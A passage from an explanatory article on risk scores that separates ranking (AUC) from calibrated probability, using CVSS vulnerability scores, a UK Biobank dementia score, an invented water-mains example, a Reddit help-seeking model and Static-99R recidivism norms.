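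This default may suit a team that would rather install an unnecessary patch than miss an attack, but it would be a poor estimate of how many flaws attackers use. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports 4,599 flaws on one large list of known exploited vulnerabilities. In January 2021, the US national database already had 16 times as many flaws with version 3.1 scores. Some attacks go unreported, and "attacked" also covers flaws with a toolkit, but the default is still probably too pessimistic for most flaws.

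FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) uses labels to show which inputs a score is missing. A score based only on the flaw's general features is labelled CVSS-B. Analysts add a T if they used information about threats and an E if they used information about the organisation's systems. Without the label, nobody could tell whether a score rests on evidence of attacks or on the default.

The same practice extends to the basic inputs. As of 2024, when a vendor announced a flaw but withheld details, analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it on a worst-case basis. This gives vendors a reason to publish more, but a high score may reflect the vendor's withholding of details rather than the danger of the flaw.

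### Analysts who disagree

An input that an analyst has filled in can be as uncertain as one left blank. The experts who checked the CVSS equation did not test whether different analysts would choose the same categories for the same flaw. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) with 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each participant scored four flaws from written descriptions, using version 3.1.

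Participants agreed least about scope, which records whether an attack can spread beyond the flawed component. One participant compared asking ten people for their opinion to tossing ten coins. On all five flaws where the researchers examined scope, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything up to 0.2 is very poor.

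Participants also disagreed about where an attacker must be. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF file could trigger, about 60% chose "local", because the faulty program runs on the victim's computer. The other 40% chose "network", because the file usually arrives over the internet. The official guidance supports "local", but it is spread across several documents, and about 30% of participants had never consulted any of them.

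These choices matter to the score. Suppose everyone agrees that such a flaw is easy to exploit, requires no account, needs the victim to open a file and gives the attacker full control. The version 3.1 formula then gives the following scores:

| Attacker's position | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Network | 8.8 | 9.6 |

Two disputed inputs can move the flaw from the middle of the "high" band to "critical". Its score is a range, like boiler B's, even though each analyst would report a single number.

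Nine months later, 59 participants rescored two of their original flaws, and 68% of them changed the severity rating of at least one. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 changed rating, 27 going up and 24 going down. This near balance suggests that people were inconsistent, not that they had become stricter or more lenient. Averaging several analysts' scores would reduce that noise, but deciding whether a PDF flaw counts as local or network would still require a clearer rule.

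These figures probably overstate the disagreement on a typical flaw. Wunder and colleagues chose inputs and types of flaw that experienced users had called troublesome, and for the second survey they chose some of the cases scored least consistently. Two of that survey's four cases were missing precautions that cannot cause damage by themselves, so it is debatable whether they should have a CVSS score at all. One participant admitted to picking a category for such a case just to get a low score. But most participants said they often scored flaws similar to the troublesome ones. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, though people who used the official documents while scoring did better.

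Version 4.0 removed scope. According to the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, analysts instead rate the harm to any "subsequent system" that the attack might affect. The survey predates that change, so it can't show whether analysts agree more about the new inputs.

### A dementia score that hides its blanks

Kavaklı and Tek's score, ITU-DESC, is a test of whether incomplete records can support a forecast. They followed people who joined UK Biobank at ages 40 to 69, between 2006 and 2010, for a median of 16.6 years. The score uses 38 inputs, including age, genes, blood tests and the time people took to complete memory tests.

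Of the 38 inputs in these records, only age was complete for everyone. Each of the other 37 was missing more often among people who later developed dementia. Among people with no missing inputs, 1.76% developed it, compared with 3.61% of those missing three or four. Differences in age, education and other background factors explained part of this, but after the researchers adjusted for them, a missing value still predicted dementia for 33 of the 37 inputs.

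A model could use these blanks to improve its ranking, but Kavaklı and Tek prevented this by replacing each blank with a value drawn at random from those recorded for other people. They were concerned that a blank may mean something different elsewhere. In UK Biobank, a missing test result goes with a higher risk of dementia. In a clinic, where doctors order a test because they suspect a disease, the people without a result may be the healthier ones, and a model that had learned the UK Biobank pattern would make mistakes. Kavaklı and Tek also avoided the usual forms of multiple imputation, because estimating a blank from a person's other answers could bring the pattern back.

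They then tested the score on 50,041 people whose data they had not used to build it, 1,138 of whom developed dementia. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who developed dementia had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, was 0.853. The best of the older scores reached 0.841 with the same random filling. When the researchers let that older model use the blanks, its AUC rose to 0.847, so hiding them had made its ranking slightly worse.

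The probabilities were also accurate for the group. The average predicted risk was 2.27%, and 2.27% of people developed dementia. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the average, was 1.02. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, the average predicted risk over ten years was 4.65% and the observed rate was 4.64%.

This accuracy came from recalibration, which uses outcome data to refit how scores convert to probabilities. Kavaklı and Tek recalibrated with isotonic regression on the same people they had used to build the score, and fitted each horizon separately. The same person therefore has one score but different probabilities of developing dementia within five years, within ten years and over the whole study. The whole-study probability has no fixed horizon, because follow-up ranged from 15.1 to 19.7 years.

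Kavaklı and Tek conclude that people can read the results as probabilities as well as a ranking, though the probabilities are specific to their study. The evidence supports this for UK Biobank as a whole but is weaker for people with many missing values. Filling those gaps with random values makes these people look more like the average participant than they are, so the score may underestimate their risk even though the overall average is right. They also tested the score only on other UK Biobank volunteers, who tend to be healthier than the general population. A doctor elsewhere would need to check the percentages against local outcomes before relying on them.

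### When missing inputs leave only a ranking

Missing inputs can make a score's ranking uncertain but leave its probability sound, so a score with incomplete inputs can still be read as a forecast. Boiler B's log is lost, so its rank could be anywhere from first to third. But if logs go missing at random, 10.4% is a sound forecast for B, because about 104 of 1,000 boilers with its age and corrosion ratings would break down within a year. Finding their logs would divide the boilers into groups with rates between 4% and 32%, but 10.4% would still be right for the 1,000 as a whole.

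Every forecast omits some information, and the base rate uses none about the individual. Adding inputs separates the group into people at higher and lower risk. In the dementia data, age alone gave an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.854 for all 38 inputs before recalibration. Removing a gene variant linked to dementia from one of the older scores lowered its AUC from 0.825 to 0.812. With enough outcomes, researchers could fit probabilities that are right on average to any of these versions, but the versions with fewer inputs would still be less able to distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

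The argument does hold when the missing inputs do not change the order and nobody has the outcome data to estimate their effect on the probabilities. Suppose the boiler score omits the weather, and a hard winter doubles every boiler's chance of breaking down. The ranking stays the same, but each forecast is half what it should be. If the association has no records from earlier hard winters, it can trust only the order. Similarly, when CVSS scores leave the threat undefined for every flaw, the shared default does not favour one flaw over another, but the scores do not indicate how likely an attack is.

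A score used in a new setting may still rank people well even if its probabilities are no longer accurate, but only if missing inputs affect everyone there in much the same way. If clinics test some patients thoroughly and others hardly at all, the ranking needs checking too.

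## How a ranking is tested and how a forecast is tested

Suppose three of the water company's ten mains, A, C and F, burst over a year. The high forecast had given the mains, from A to J, chances of 60%, 50%, 42%, 35%, 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 13% and 10%. The company can test the ranking by checking whether the mains that burst were near the top of its list, and test the forecast by checking whether the percentages were right.

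### Counting pairs

Discrimination is how well a score ranks items that had the event above items that did not. The usual measure is the AUC. To calculate it, the company pairs every main that burst with every main that did not and finds the share of pairs in which the burst main had the higher score, counting a tie as half.

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (items with the event × items without it)

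Pairing each of the three bursts with each of the seven survivors gives 21 pairs. A scored higher than all seven survivors, C scored higher than six (all but B), and F scored higher than four (G, H, I and J). That makes 17 pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 17/21, or 0.81. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

The half credit matters when a score has few levels. If the company published only two grades, high for A to E and low for F to J, 8 pairs would be in the right order, 10 would be tied and 3 would be wrong. With half credit for ties, the AUC would be 13/21, or 0.62. With no credit it would be 0.38, which looks worse than chance, and with full credit it would be 0.86, which looks better than the original scores. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) defines AUC as the chance that an item with the event scores at least as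 high as one without it. This definition works when there are no ties, but it would give an AUC of 1 to a list of identical scores.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve starts at the bottom left of a square and follows the list from A to J, rising by a third of the square's height for each main that burst and moving right by a seventh of its width for each that survived. The area under it is 17/21 of the square. Each point on the curve corresponds to a possible cutoff, so AUC summarises the ranking over every cutoff.

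An AUC based on three bursts is very imprecise. If J had burst instead of F, the AUC would have been 0.62. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.17 here, compared with 0.016 for 1,000 mains with 300 bursts. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, cites a review of nine tools used in sentencing, whose AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, they ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, so some of the wider spread was probably noise.

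### Events near the top of the list

If the company can replace only three mains, it needs to know how many of the bursts were among its top three. Top-k capture is the share of all events that fall among the k highest-scoring items. The top three mains include A and C, which both burst, so they capture two of the three bursts, or 67%. The top five also capture 67%, and the top six capture all three bursts. Picking three mains at random would capture 30% of the bursts on average.

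A ranking with a higher AUC can capture fewer events in its top k places. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give an example with ten people, five of whom have the event, and k set to five. One ranking has an AUC of 0.84 and puts three of the five in its top half. Another has an AUC of 0.64 but puts four of them there. The second ranking puts one person with the event last and one person without it first, and those two mistakes account for all nine of its wrongly ordered pairs. AUC counts every pair equally, while top-k capture depends only on who is in the top half.

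A related measure is the share of the k highest-ranked people who had the event. A German study of tools for predicting reoffending, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), found that AUC could differ unacceptably from this measure, which it described as closer to how judges make decisions.

AUC also doesn't show how often a warning will be right. Suppose a tool flags 70% of the people who will have the event and 30% of those who won't. If half the population has the event, 70% of the flags are right. If 10% have it, 21% are right, and if 3% have it, only 7% are, because the false alarms come from a much larger group. The tool ranks people equally well in all three populations. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives rough figures of 70%, 25% and 10% at the same three base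 rates for a tool with an AUC of about 0.70. The exact figures depend on the cutoff.

### Levels of calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

The lowest level concerns only the average. The probabilities in the high forecast add up to 3 expected bursts, and 3 mains burst, so the ratio of observed to expected events is 1. If we halve every probability, the expected number falls to 1.5 and the ratio rises to 2, but the AUC is still 0.81 because the order is the same. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave its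 AUC unchanged, but a doctor who followed the reduced probabilities would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

The average forecast can be right even if the individual forecasts are badly wrong. If the company reversed its forecasts, giving A's 60% to J, J's 10% to A and so on, it would still expect 3 bursts, but the AUC would fall to 0.19.

The second level adds a check on how spread out the probabilities are. Researchers convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), take the logarithm, and fit this equation to the outcomes:

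log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the forecast

Calibration can be tested by fitting a model in which the log odds of the outcome equal *a* plus *b* times the log odds of the forecast. The calibration intercept is the estimate of *a* with *b* held at 1, and it is above 0 if the forecasts are too low overall. The calibration slope is the estimate of *b* when both are estimated together, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and *a* at 0, forecasts of 90% and 10% should have been 75% and 25%.

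When researchers tested the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its ranking was good (AUC 0.91) and so was the spread of its forecasts (slope 0.93). But the forecasts were too low overall. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, and the intercept was 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds of a forecast multiplies the odds by about 2.25, which turns a 10% forecast into 20%.

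The third level requires forecasts to be right at every value, so of all the women given a 20% chance of a malignant tumour, 20% should have one. A calibration curve tests this by plotting the observed rate against the forecast. Perfect forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the forecasts were too high. Analysts often draw the curve by dividing people into ten groups, but a group can mix very different forecasts, and moving its boundaries changes the plot. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve with confidence intervals. They advise against relying on a significance test, since a poor model can pass if there are few patients, and a good model can fail over a trivial error if there are very many.

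The strictest level of calibration requires the forecast to be right for every combination of inputs. The 18% forecast for people with HIV in UCSF's example was right for people with a CD4 count below 500 as a group, but much too low for someone with a count of 40. A forecast can therefore match the observed rate among the people who receive it and still be wrong for some whom its own inputs could identify. Van Calster and colleagues consider this level practically unachievable.

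Now suppose the company gives every main the base rate, 30%. It expects 3 bursts and gets 3, so the calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. But all 21 pairs are tied, so the AUC is 0.5 and the forecasts don't rank the mains. The company would have to choose its top three arbitrarily, as happens on a smaller scale when software flaws tie at a cutoff. The slope cannot be calculated because the forecasts are all the same.

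### The Brier score

The Brier score measures discrimination and calibration together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event, so a lower score is better. Main A had a 60% forecast chance of bursting and burst, which adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the total before averaging. Main B had a 50% forecast chance and survived, which adds 0.25.

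| Forecast for the ten mains | Expected bursts | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High forecast | 3 | 0.81 | 0.161 |
| High forecast, halved | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.202 |
| 30% for every main | 3 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Low forecast | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.272 |
| High forecast, reversed | 3 | 0.19 | 0.305 |

A forecaster who wants a good Brier score should state the true probability. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest only when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call such a measure strictly proper. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) notes that AUC is proper but not strictly so. The true probabilities give the best expected AUC, but so does any other set of numbers in the same order.

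The halved forecast and the constant 30% have similar Brier scores but opposite faults. To separate such faults, we can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The split requires groups of items with the same forecast. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed rate, so despite the name a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed rate and the overall rate. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which no forecaster can change. The split doesn't work for the ten mains because each has a different forecast, but it works for UCSF's three laboratories, which gave the same forecast to 100 or more patients at a time.

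| Laboratory | AUC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleakhaus (50%, 35%, 20%) | 0.65 | 0.0231 | 0.0086 | 0.1620 | 0.1765 |
| PolyANA (25%, 10%, 5%) | 0.65 | 0.0050 | 0.0086 | 0.1620 | 0.1583 |
| AgnoSIA (20% for everyone) | 0.50 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1620 | 0.1620 |

Bleakhaus and PolyANA sort the patients into the same thirds, so they have the same resolution. PolyANA's percentages are closer to the observed rates of 33%, 17% and 11%, which gives it the best score. Bleakhaus does worse than AgnoSIA, which doesn't rank the patients, because Bleakhaus's calibration errors outweigh the benefit of sorting them. If Bleakhaus replaced its percentages with the observed rates, its score on these patients would fall to 0.1534. But resolution doesn't fully test ranking, because it would be the same if a laboratory gave its highest forecasts to the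 patients at lowest risk.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare across populations. A forecaster who gives everyone the base rate scores 0.25 if half the population has the event, 0.09 if 10% do and about 0.01 if 1% do. (The preprint by Van Calster and colleagues mistakenly gives 0.09 for a base rate of 1%.) A Brier score of 0.01 may therefore only mean that the event is rare. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the Brier score by the score of the base-rate forecast and subtracting the result from 1. PolyANA's scaled score is about 2% and Bleakhaus's is about −9%.

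### Recalibration

Recalibration on new outcomes is the step that turns a ranking into a forecast. The two main methods are logistic and isotonic regression.

Logistic recalibration uses the same equation as the calibration slope. The analyst estimates *a* and *b* from the outcomes, then puts each old forecast through the equation to get a new one. A score that is not a probability, such as the company's scale from 0 to 100, can replace the forecast's log-odds in the equation. Machine-learning researchers call this version Platt scaling.

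Isotonic regression, which Menon and colleagues used, starts from the lowest score and treats each outcome as 0% or 100%. Whenever a higher-scoring item has a lower value than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives them the average of all their outcomes. It repeats this until values never fall as scores rise. For example, F burst, but E and D, the mains with the next two higher scores, did not, so all three get 33%.

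The table shows the results of applying both methods to the halved forecast. The logistic version holds *b* at 1 and adjusts only *a*, which multiplies all the odds by about 2.6.

| Main | Burst | Halved forecast | After logistic | After isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | 53% | 100% |
| B | No | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| C | Yes | 21% | 41% | 50% |
| D | No | 17.5% | 35% | 33% |
| E | No | 15% | 31% | 33% |
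| F | Yes | 12.5% | 27% | 33% |
| G | No | 10% | 22% | 0% |
| H | No | 7.5% | 17% | 0% |
| I | No | 6.5% | 15% | 0% |
| J | No | 5% | 12% | 0% |
| Expected bursts | | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

Both methods bring the expected number of bursts back to 3. The logistic map is strictly increasing when *b* is above 0, so a main with a higher old forecast always gets a higher new one. The AUC and top-k capture therefore stay the same, and this kind of recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking.

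Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. Here the ties raise the AUC from 0.81 to 0.88 because some wrongly ordered pairs now count as half correct. The gain is not real, because the AUC was measured on the same bursts that the method used to decide which mains should share a score. When Kavaklı and Tek tested their dementia score on new people, isotonic recalibration left its AUC almost unchanged.

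The outcome data must match the forecast the company wants to make. To forecast the chance of a burst within a year, the company needs a full year of records for mains like the ones it will score, including those that did not burst. Ten mains are far too few, as the isotonic forecasts of 0% and 100% show. Estimating a burst rate of about 10% to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 mains. Logistic regression can work with less data than isotonic regression because it estimates only one or two numbers, but its forecasts will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape from the one it assumes. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations to use at least 100 to 200 events, and at least as many non-events, when checking a model's performance.

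Improving a model's probabilities can worsen its results on some popular measures. After logistic recalibration, ADNEX's calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal, but the share of women it classified correctly at a 10% cutoff fell. Its forecasts had been too low, so correcting them moved more women above the cutoff, and the model flagged more malignant tumours but also more benign ones. The share of correct classifications treats missing a malignant tumour and flagging a benign one as equally bad, though a 10% cutoff implies that missing a malignant tumour is nine times worse.

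### A Reddit model that ranks well and overestimates risk

*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,337 people who posted in general Reddit forums, such as those for films or cooking. It tried to predict who would later post in a forum about depression, anxiety or another mental health topic, which it treated as a sign of seeking help. By June 2026, 766 people (12.1%) had done so.

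Their main model combined the words people used with their activity, such as how much they posted and in how many forums. Its concordance index was 0.823 on users it had not been trained on. This index, which extends AUC to events that happen at different times, is the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two users has the event sooner. When the researchers trained the model on people who first posted before 2022 and tested it on people who joined later, the index was 0.856.

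The probabilities were much less successful. The model overestimated the chance that people would seek help at every level of predicted risk, as shown by a calibration curve that lies below the diagonal. Ahmed and colleagues show the curve but give no figure for the size of the error. They conclude that the model needs isotonic regression or Platt scaling before anyone interprets its risk scores.

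The researchers attribute the error to the low event rate and the lack of a calibration step. Only the second explanation is convincing, because a low event rate does not by itself make forecasts too high. A forecast of 12.1% for everyone would have been right on average. A second model, using only text, also overestimated risk when they tested it on people who had joined since 2022. This may be because those people had less time to reach a mental health forum than the people in its training data.

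The ranking score of 0.823 may also be inflated. The model's inputs include a user's number of posts and posts per week, both counted up to the event or the end of the study. Dividing the first by the second gives the length of time over which the user posted, which is close to what the model is supposed to predict. A more flexible model using only activity reached 0.941, and these two inputs contributed most to its ranking. A fairer test would count each user's posts over the same fixed period and then track what the users did afterward.

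Which model ranked users better also depended on the measure. The model using activity alone put the whole list in better order than the one using text alone, with a concordance index of 0.797 against 0.763. But it scored lower on a measure of how many flagged users went on to seek help, at 0.162 against 0.244, where chance would give about 0.121.

### The dispute over AUC

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that government agencies rely on AUC for claims it cannot support. Their main example is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to assess how likely people are to reoffend after leaving federal prison. A 2019 report described PATTERN as "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than their average. Since a useless score has an AUC of 0.5, not 0, that percentage has no clear meaning. A 2020 report called the tool racially neutral because its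 AUC was nearly equal across racial groups. But if one group got the high forecast for the water mains and another got the halved version, both forecasts would have an AUC of 0.81, even though the risks forecast for the second group would be half what they should be.

They also object that AUC hides the choice of cutoff. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each event caught, and the Department of Justice has changed PATTERN's cutoffs several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. An agency that defends its tool with a single AUC doesn't have to explain that choice. There is also no agreed standard for a good AUC. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal justice tools, cites 0.70 as "adequate", while Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues quote a hiring company that considered anything above 0.60 fairly good.

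Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that most of these faults come from relying on any one measure. Several of them have built such models for schools. They object most to using accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, as the standard for judging AUC. Predicting that no main will burst would have been 70% accurate in the example, and it would be 97% accurate if only 3% of mains burst. AUC does not rise in this way just because the event is rare. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that rare events make an AUC less precise, but a confidence interval can show by how much.

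Baker and colleagues are right that accuracy is a poor replacement for AUC, and Van Calster and colleagues also reject the claim that AUC misleads when events are rare. But Baker and colleagues accept the most important criticism in their reply, that AUC does not measure calibration, and add that many other measures don't either. An agency that reports only AUC therefore has evidence for a ranking but not for the percentages, however large its study.

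### Measures to report together

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for medical models that predict whether an event will happen. They wanted measures on which an incorrect model could not be expected to do better than the correct one, and which kept statistical performance separate from the consequences of a decision. Seventeen met both conditions. Only F1 met neither. This measure, popular in machine learning, combines the share of events a model flags with the share of its flags that are right.

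*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), like its earlier version, recommends reporting a core set of four together: the AUC, a calibration curve, a measure of whether the model improves decisions, such as net benefit, and a plot of the forecasts for people with and without the event. The last plot shows things that a single number cannot show, such as whether a model with a good AUC gives most people who have the event a high forecast or one only slightly higher than everyone else's.

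The Brier score is not in the core set, because a change in it could come from either ranking or calibration. Van Calster and colleagues still consider it useful for choosing between models tested on the same data, since the base rate is then the same for all of them. Zhu and colleagues value it when one model ranks better and another is better calibrated. The ordinary score weights all cutoffs equally, so their version gives more weight to the cutoffs that matter for a particular treatment.

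If researchers build and test a model on the same population, the average forecast should be close to the observed rate, and Van Calster and colleagues accept a check of the average and the slope in place of the calibration curve. They consider calibration more important when researchers test the model in another hospital, country or period, where the base rate and the patients may differ.

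## What a reoffending score says about a group and about one person

Courts and prison services often apply a risk score to people outside the research that produced it, and calibration matters most in those cases. Static-99R, a ten-item score for men charged with or convicted of a sexual offence, is a good example because researchers have followed up men with known scores in more than 20 samples from several countries.

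Evaluators take most of the items from criminal records. Prior sex offences add up to 3 points, and age at release counts for between −3 and 1. The other eight items are worth one point each: never having lived with a partner for two years, a conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the latest sexual offence, earlier convictions for non-sexual violence, earlier sentencing dates, a conviction for a sexual offence without contact, an unrelated victim, a stranger victim, and a male victim. The total can run from −3 to 12.

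The wide range for age corrects for the tendency of such scores to overestimate the risk of older men. The scores usually come from samples with an average age well under 50, and crime of all types declines with age. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (Helmus, Thornton and colleagues, 2011) therefore revised the scoring of the original Static-99.

### Several figures for one score

Suppose a man scores 6. His evaluator can look up that score in the *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which gives recidivism rates for two reference groups. In this section, recidivism means a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence. The routine samples roughly represent everyone with a sexual offence in a correctional system. The high-risk samples consist of men whom the authorities had already identified as dangerous or in need of intensive treatment.

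| Figure | Score of 2 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| Relative risk | 1.00 | 3.77 |
| Five-year rate, routine samples | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| Five-year rate, high-risk samples | 11.3% | 25.7% |
| Ten-year rate, routine samples | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Ten-year rate, high-risk samples | 19.1% | 37.3% |
| Projected 20-year rate, routine samples | 8.9% | 31.2% |
| Projected 20-year rate, high-risk samples | 22.3% | 44.5% |

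The percentile is a ranking. In four Canadian samples with 2,011 men, 92.4% scored below 6, 3.6% scored exactly 6 and 4.0% scored higher. The percentile for a score of 6 is 94.2 because it counts half of the men who tied at 6 as lower. One of the workbook's model reports says that a man with a 6 scored higher than 94% of others, but the correct figure is about 92%.

The relative risk compares him with men who scored 2, the median. It comes from data on 4,037 men in eight routine samples and a model in which each extra point multiplies the rate of new offences by about 1.39, so four extra points multiply it by 3.77. The model assumes that the step from 2 to 3 multiplies the rate by the same amount as the step from 5 to 6.

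Only the last six rows are forecasts. For a score of 6, they range from 17.6% to 44.5%, depending on the time horizon and the reference group.

### What "well above average risk" means

The workbook labels every score of 6 or more "well above average risk", but most men with this label in the samples had no new charge or conviction within five or ten years. Within five years, 169 of the 698 in the routine samples (24%) and 78 of the 280 in the high-risk samples (28%) had a new charge or conviction. The ten-year rates, which come from fewer samples, were 35% in the routine samples and 40% in the high-risk ones.

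The label "well above average" is still accurate as a description of relative risk. The average five-year rate in the routine samples was 6.7%, and 24% is 3.6 times as high. The label is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean "likely". The workbook advises evaluators to use the neutral name "Level IVb" instead of the label or beside it. The classification behind these levels also has a Level V, for people who are virtually certain to reoffend, with a five-year rate above 85%, but Static-99R does not place anyone in it.

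Most recidivists did not have the label either. Of the 483 men in the routine samples with a new charge or conviction, 314 had scored below 6. Men who scored below 6 were individually less likely to reoffend, but there were far more of them.

The share of labelled men who reoffend can be much smaller than 24% where reoffending is rare. *The key role of base rates* (2025), a Swiss review of four tools, combined each tool's record of hits and false alarms with base rates from several countries. For sexual offences, it estimated that 3% to 13% of the people a tool flags will reoffend. It recommends relying mainly on the percentile and treating expected rates with caution.

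A man without a new charge may still have offended. In *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted of Sexual Offences*, Helmus (2021) lists undetected offending among the reasons published rates may be too low. She also gives reasons they may be too high, such as a decline in recorded crime and the inclusion of offences that may not concern a court.

### A stable ranking with unstable rates

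In *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R*, Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012) combined results for 8,106 men in 23 samples. They pointed out that many studies had tested whether such scores rank offenders correctly, but almost none had tested whether the rates attached to the scores are right.

In *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R*, Helmus and Thornton (2015) report that Static-99R separated higher-risk from lower-risk men with what they called remarkable consistency, but that the reoffending rates at each score varied between samples by more than chance could explain. At a score of 2, the predicted rate was as low as 3% in some samples and as high as 20% in others. A man with a 2 in one of the highest-rate samples was more likely to reoffend than a man with a 6 in the routine samples. Helmus and Thornton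 conclude that no score has a single reoffending rate, which is why evaluators now have to choose between sets of norms.

This is similar to the water company's case, where two engineers ranked the mains in the same order but disagreed on every probability. Here, though, both forecasts can be right, each for its own population.

### Why the rates differ

Preselection is the best-documented cause. The high-risk samples include Danish men sent for psychiatric evaluation before trial and Canadian men kept in prison for their full sentence. Most Canadian prisoners leave after two-thirds of their sentence, unless the parole board finds that they pose a significant risk of a serious offence.

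The workbook uses one Canadian study in two ways. For the first, all 663 men help to set the percentiles, because together they are close to a routine sample. For the second, the researchers could not use the men who had left early, because they had no record of what happened between a man's release and the official end of his sentence. The 198 men who had stayed to the end count as a high-risk sample, although nobody set out to study dangerous men.

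Preselection matters because the people doing the selecting know things that the score leaves out. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* cites several studies in which changeable factors improved on the original Static-99's predictions. Helmus reports that year of release, type of offence and definition of recidivism did not meaningfully explain why the rates vary between samples. She thinks the most likely explanation is that men with the same score have more of these changeable problems in some samples than in others. That is plausible, but she also says that researchers do not yet fully understand the variation.

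Detection affects the rates as well. Some samples count convictions, some count charges, and the Californian ones count arrests. A man can also drop out of the records without changing his behaviour. Lee and Hanson (2021), as summarised by Palo Alto University, warn that some immigrant groups appear to have unexpectedly low rates because the authorities deport many of their members. When researchers excluded deported men, the rates for Latino men became comparable to the norms.

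Longer follow-up also raises the rate, though it cannot explain why five-year rates differ between samples. It matters when someone applies a rate to a man who has already been free for some time. In the routine samples, a man with a score of 6 has a 17.6% chance of recidivism in the first five years and a 25.0% chance in the first ten. If he gets through the first five years without a new sexual offence, his chance in the next five is only about 9%. His score is still 6, because Static-99R measures his position at release. The workbook lets evaluators adjust for time spent in the community without a sexual offence. A new conviction for a non-sexual offence sets him back by 3.3 years.

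Finally, researchers have studied dangerous men more than others. Helmus describes an early review of 61 studies in which 13% of 23,393 men reoffended over four to five years. In the 12 routine samples, the five-year rate was about 7%, and in a Texan study of more than 17,000 men, police rearrested 4% for a sexual offence within five years. She says the rates differ partly because prisons and intensive treatment programmes keep the most detailed records. Researchers still have no norms for men preselected as low risk.

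### Relative risk is not fully portable either

The workbook's tables show that relative risk varies between samples, so evaluators cannot simply apply the same relative risk to every population and adjust only for the local base rate. In the routine samples, the five-year rate at a score of 6 is 3.8 times the rate at 2 (17.6% against 4.6%). In the high-risk samples, it is 2.3 times (25.7% against 11.3%).

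Part of this difference arises because no rate can exceed 100%, so the same rise in the odds gives a smaller ratio when rates are already high. In the routine samples, the odds of recidivism at a score of 6 are about 4.4 times the odds at 2. If that also held in the high-risk samples, the rate at 6 would be about 36%, or 3.2 times the rate at 2. The published rate is well below that, so the score must also be worse at separating recidivists from non-recidivists among preselected men. The counts in the workbook also give a lower AUC for the high-risk samples (0.64) than for the routine ones (0.74). Helmus and Thornton found lower discrimination in preselected samples too when they examined individual items.

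An invented example shows how selection can do this. Suppose that men with few current problems, such as drinking or hostility, have a recidivism rate of 4% at a score of 2 and 8% at a score of 6. Men with many problems have rates of 14% and 28%. In both groups, the rate at a score of 6 is twice the rate at a score of 2. In an ordinary prison, 10% of the men who score 2 and 50% of those who score 6 have many problems. A special unit selects men for their problems, so 70% of its men have many, whatever their score.

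| Score | Few problems | Many problems | Ordinary prison | Special unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| 6 | 8% | 28% | 18% | 22% |

The relative risk is 3.6 in the prison and 2 in the unit. In the prison, a high score is also a sign that a man probably has many problems, but it isn't in the unit, because a man with a low score is there only if he has many problems.

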